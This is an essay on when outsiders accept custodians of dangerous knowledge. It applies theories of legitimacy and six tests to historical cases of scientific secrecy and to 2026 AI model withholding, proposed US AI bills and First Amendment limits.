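How long a secret lasted is a poor guide to whether outsiders thought the custodian had any right to keep it. Stephen Arnon withheld the botulinum sequence from publication for 14 months, and other specialists resented it. The biologists who asked for a pause in recombinant DNA work in 1974 had no legal power, yet their colleagues everywhere complied.

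### Why people accept an organisation, and when they should

Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished three forms of legitimacy. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when it serves people's interests, moral legitimacy when they approve of it, and cognitive legitimacy when they understand it and take it for granted. Szilard's 1935 proposal for secrecy had none of these, because physicists stood to lose credit, thought secrecy was wrong, and had no precedent for it. By the time Breit wrote to journal editors in 1940, the war had given physicists a moral reason to agree.

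Suchman later helped to revise this account in *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which defines legitimacy as the perceived appropriateness of an organisation to a social system. The paper describes four states an organisation can be in: accepted without much thought, examined and judged proper, under debate, or illegitimate. Regulators, the press, colleagues and the public each judge an organisation separately, so it can be in several of these states at once.

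Deephouse and colleagues also cite an older distinction between critics who accept an organisation's purpose but think it does the job badly and critics who reject the purpose. Paul Keim's complaint that Arnon shared the strain too late was of the first, milder kind, whereas George Davida rejected the purpose of the NSA's review of cryptography papers. A custodian can answer Keim's complaint by sharing more, but no improvement in the NSA's procedure would have satisfied Davida.

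Buchanan and Keohane ask when people ought to support an institution that no electorate controls. They expect it to have the continuing consent of democratic states, and they add three criteria. The institution should not persist in violating basic human rights, it should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and its conduct should match its professed goals and procedures. Meeting more of these three criteria strengthens its claim to support, but an institution that fails one may still deserve support if the alternatives are bad enough and it has the means and the will to correct the fault.

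Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these conditions, so Buchanan and Keohane also expect it to justify its important decisions in public and let outsiders challenge them. They liken an institution that won't do this to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic examine the car, since a sensible buyer will assume the worst. This standard need not condemn every custodian, even though all of them withhold information. A buyer can rely on a trustworthy mechanic without seeing the engine's blueprints, and a custodian can likewise keep a recipe secret while letting an independent expert examine the reasons for secrecy.

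Keohane later adapted the standard to situations that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public. A laboratory or company is in a similar situation when it alone decides what others may know.

### Six tests

Together, the two accounts suggest six questions about a custodian. Can outsiders check its reasons? Does it apply the same rule to everyone? Can people appeal its decisions? Does the secrecy have an end date? Does the custodian profit from the secret? Do the people at risk have a say?

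Giving reasons that outsiders could check helped most in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where both sides praised the citizens' board. The NSA kept its reasons secret and won only lukewarm support from the professional societies. But evidence does not guarantee agreement, as the biosecurity board's members split 12 to 6 over one of the bird flu papers even though they had all read the same papers and heard the same secret briefing.

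Project Zero gains credibility from applying its 90-day deadline to Google's own products. Buchanan and Keohane describe the opposite at the International Monetary Fund, which in the 1990s relaxed its conditions for countries with powerful patrons. Equal treatment was not enough to win over many researchers, who rejected the Organization for Internet Safety's timetable because software companies had written it. Tiered access is unequal by design, so its fairness depends on whether the custodian judges all applicants by the same published criteria.

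Whether outsiders accepted a custodian had little to do with whether they could appeal its decisions. The NSA's procedure had the most formal appeal, to a committee whose members held security clearances, but it won only partial support. The recombinant DNA moratorium had no appeal, yet nobody is known to have broken it. Appeals matter more when a custodian decides on individual requests. Arnon, for example, turned away experienced specialists who then had nowhere else to go.

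Berg's committee called for a conference early the following year, so biologists knew roughly how long they would have to wait. Google set no date for releasing its quantum circuits, and a member of its team later concluded that it should have published them. Yet flu researchers let a 60-day moratorium run for a year, and the appeal not to build mirror bacteria has no end date. People seem to tolerate an open-ended restriction when it barely affects their work, and few laboratories are close to building a mirror cell.

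Profit raises suspicion even when the danger is real. Critics accused OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 for publicity, and Anthropic sold access to the model it called too dangerous for general release. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim thought it read as though business interests had won. A weak draft can also be an attempt to get something passed, so readers cannot determine Anthropic's motive from the text alone.

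Giving up profit does not necessarily earn trust. Consumer Watchdog remained suspicious of Google after the company held back its face-search tool. Outsiders also do not always know who profits. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) reviews Benjamin Wilson's history of Cold War scientists who advised the government and campaigned for arms control while working privately for weapons makers. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin became models of the independent expert, although both had contracts with weapons makers.

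Almost every custodian failed to give the people at risk a say. The WHO's first meeting on bird flu was made up mostly of flu researchers, and nobody consulted the people whose faces ended up in Clearview's database. Buchanan and Keohane would not consider it enough that these custodians answered to somebody. They point out that the World Bank has long been accountable to its largest donors, which does little for the people its decisions affect. The main exception was Cambridge, where residents had a say and allowed most of the research to proceed.

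### Why wartime censorship was different

Breit's committee did badly on most of these tests. It had no formal appeal process or end date, it gave the public no say, and few editors could have known how far Germany had got with uranium. The editors cooperated anyway, and so did nearly all the leading physicists.

Buchanan and Keohane's exception for grim alternatives fits this case well. In June 1940 France was collapsing, no American law yet covered privately funded fission research, and the only obvious alternative was to go on printing papers that Germany could read. The committee's main injustice was to the authors whose papers it held back, and it meant to correct this by publishing their work later.

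Any custodian can claim an emergency. The physicists' claim was unusually easy to believe because everyone knew there was a war, even if they didn't know what was happening in German laboratories. The NSA asked for cooperation in peacetime, and only people with a security clearance could see the emergency it described.

### Peers, governments and the public

| Custodian | Peers | Governments | The wider public |
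|---|---|---|---|
| Breit's committee, 1940 | Cooperated | Joined in, then took over | Learned of it from the press |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | Complied everywhere | Turned it into guidelines | Demanded a local inquiry in Cambridge |
| NSA review of papers, 1981 | Divided | Congress would not make it compulsory | Press had attacked earlier secrecy orders |
| Arnon's toxin sequence, 2013 | Specialists objected | Federal agencies kept asking for the strain | Heard little until reporters obtained emails |
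| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Partners cooperated, a rival objected | Briefly shut down its successors | Advocacy groups asked for public rules |

A custodian's peers were the easiest people to persuade. They understood the danger, often knew the custodian personally, and could expect to see the withheld material before anyone else. Their approval is weak evidence that an arrangement was justified, because this closeness also gave them a stake in it. The biologists at Asilomar approved a system that left control of their laboratories largely to scientists, and people who lived near those laboratories were less satisfied with it.

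Governments mostly tolerated private secrecy until they wanted the knowledge for themselves or feared blame for its release. The public usually had no opinion because it had not heard of the arrangement. Its silence is hard to interpret. Deephouse and colleagues call an organisation "accepted" only when people take it for granted, which they cannot do if they do not know it exists.

Resentment of AI companies was plain by September 2026. In a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), signatories including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen asked Congress to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. They acknowledged that voluntary transparency had improved, but objected that the companies decided how far it went. The signatories are organised campaigners, whose views may differ from those of people who have never thought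 about the subject.

Polls could help fill that gap if they asked whom people trust to decide. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) mention in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a poll by their publication, the AI news site Transformer, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. But a voter could want a slowdown and still trust neither the companies nor the government to decide who may use a dangerous model.

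### How custody passed to other institutions

The state took over the physicists' arrangement, first through the Army and then through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. For recombinant DNA and software flaws, public bodies gradually turned private customs into rules. The biologists' levels of containment became federal guidelines and a Cambridge ordinance, and the European Union made parts of coordinated disclosure compulsory. In cryptography, open publication became normal as the NSA's review faded. OpenAI ended its restriction on GPT-2 by releasing the full model, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's private research programme largely failed.

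Whether outsiders accepted the custodian depended largely on who else needed the knowledge. The government wanted atomic weapons and no civilian had a use for one, so physicists had few allies when the state took control. The NSA wanted control over ciphers just as much, but banks and manufacturers needed good ones, and Congress declined to help the agency. Cambridge saw recombinant DNA as a danger mainly to people near the laboratories, which made inspection a natural remedy. This pattern rests on very few cases, and the war alone may explain the atomic one.

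Some private rules have survived without any of these endings. DNA companies still screen orders under their own protocol, and Project Zero still sets its own deadline. Both leave outsiders some choice, because a customer can go to another supplier and a manufacturer can fix its product before the flaw is made public. People may accept a custodian more readily when they don't entirely depend on it.

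### Three bills before Congress

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos helped start the move towards public rules for AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that the announcement of the model's cyberattack abilities had motivated her to support a frontier AI bill, according to the think tank LawAI. She and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, an idea for which Trahan had already faced considerable criticism.

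In July the two supported a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, and it still aimed to replace state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. By early December it was competing with the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

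Hashim and colleagues find that all three proposals share the same basic structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange for advanced models to be evaluated, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main control |
|---|---|---|
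| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Binding government standards, and power to block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence before any advanced model is released |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. One of its sponsors explained, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Act's evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which matters because a company can keep a dangerous model to itself. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI, the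 government's AI testing centre, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Any of the bills would do better than Project Glasswing on several of the six tests. Elected legislators would have written the rules, which would apply equally to every developer covered. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also promise due process. The Act would give its evaluators a legal right to see what a company withholds, whereas METR saw Anthropic's unpublished examples only because Anthropic agreed. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also favoured independent monitors inside companies, and cited social media as an example of what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves. A monitor's independence depends partly on who pays it and who can dismiss it.

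The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. An open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview appeared in under five months. During those 18 months, the government could stop a model without most of the ordinary rules meant to make such decisions predictable. Only one Republican backs the bill so far, and none of the three bills has become law.

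The executive branch has acted ahead of Congress. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licences would formalise what the Trump administration already does. They report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

### What the Constitution allows

A government that takes over custody of AI could license the release of models, classify the research behind them, or both. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider both policies sound but expect American courts to treat them very differently. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and makes courts especially wary of prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it happens.

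Mark and Scher think that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional unless the government can show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be hard to show for a paper whose dangers depend on what other people build years later. The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent for classifying private research, but the courts have never settled whether doing so is constitutional.

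Licensing a model is legally easier. Mark and Scher expect courts to regard it as an administrative restraint, which courts are more likely to permit if the procedure has proper safeguards. They also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms in a model but not its weights. In the closest precedent, from the 1990s, a researcher named Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court agreed that the program was speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the form of a program that instructs a machine rather than communicating with people. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

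The government would therefore have more power over a working tool than over an idea or a method. This suits the AI companies now, since they withhold their model weights most carefully. That power would do much less to stop an academic from publishing a cheaper way to train a similar model.

Mark and Scher identify slow rule-making as the largest obstacle to licensing. Federal agencies generally need clear authority from Congress to regulate something this important, and then have to follow lengthy procedures. Those procedures give companies notice and a chance to object, so a law that skipped them to keep up with AI would also remove some of the reasons to trust the regulator.

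### Would state control be worse?

Some of the strongest objections to private custody also apply to governments. Buchanan and Keohane argue that public discussion can repair the harm from too much openness, but that democracy has no remedy for secret action by officials who are not accountable to the public. Officials did not explain the danger in either the 1978 order that silenced Davida or the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. A government may also want the knowledge for its own use, as the NSA did, and can then describe its advantage as national security.

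Outside experts are only a partial remedy. According to Matias's account of Wilson's history, even conflict-of-interest policies ended up shielding the Cold War advisers from scrutiny. Matias concludes that independent evaluators of AI need stable jobs outside the industry.

Defenders of state control can answer that its mistakes are easier to reverse. The Patent Office lifted its order against Davida within about two months, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days. No outsider could have forced Anthropic to admit a security firm it had excluded from Project Glasswing. But both reversals followed intense publicity, and a secret order would not have faced the same pressure. Another state control, the born-secret rule, has lasted since 1946.

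Outsiders' acceptance depended more on whether they knew the custodian's rules than on whether the custodian was public or private. Arnon, who refused almost everyone, worked for a state health department. Project Zero belongs to Google, yet most manufacturers fix their products within its deadline, which they know in advance and which Google also has to meet.
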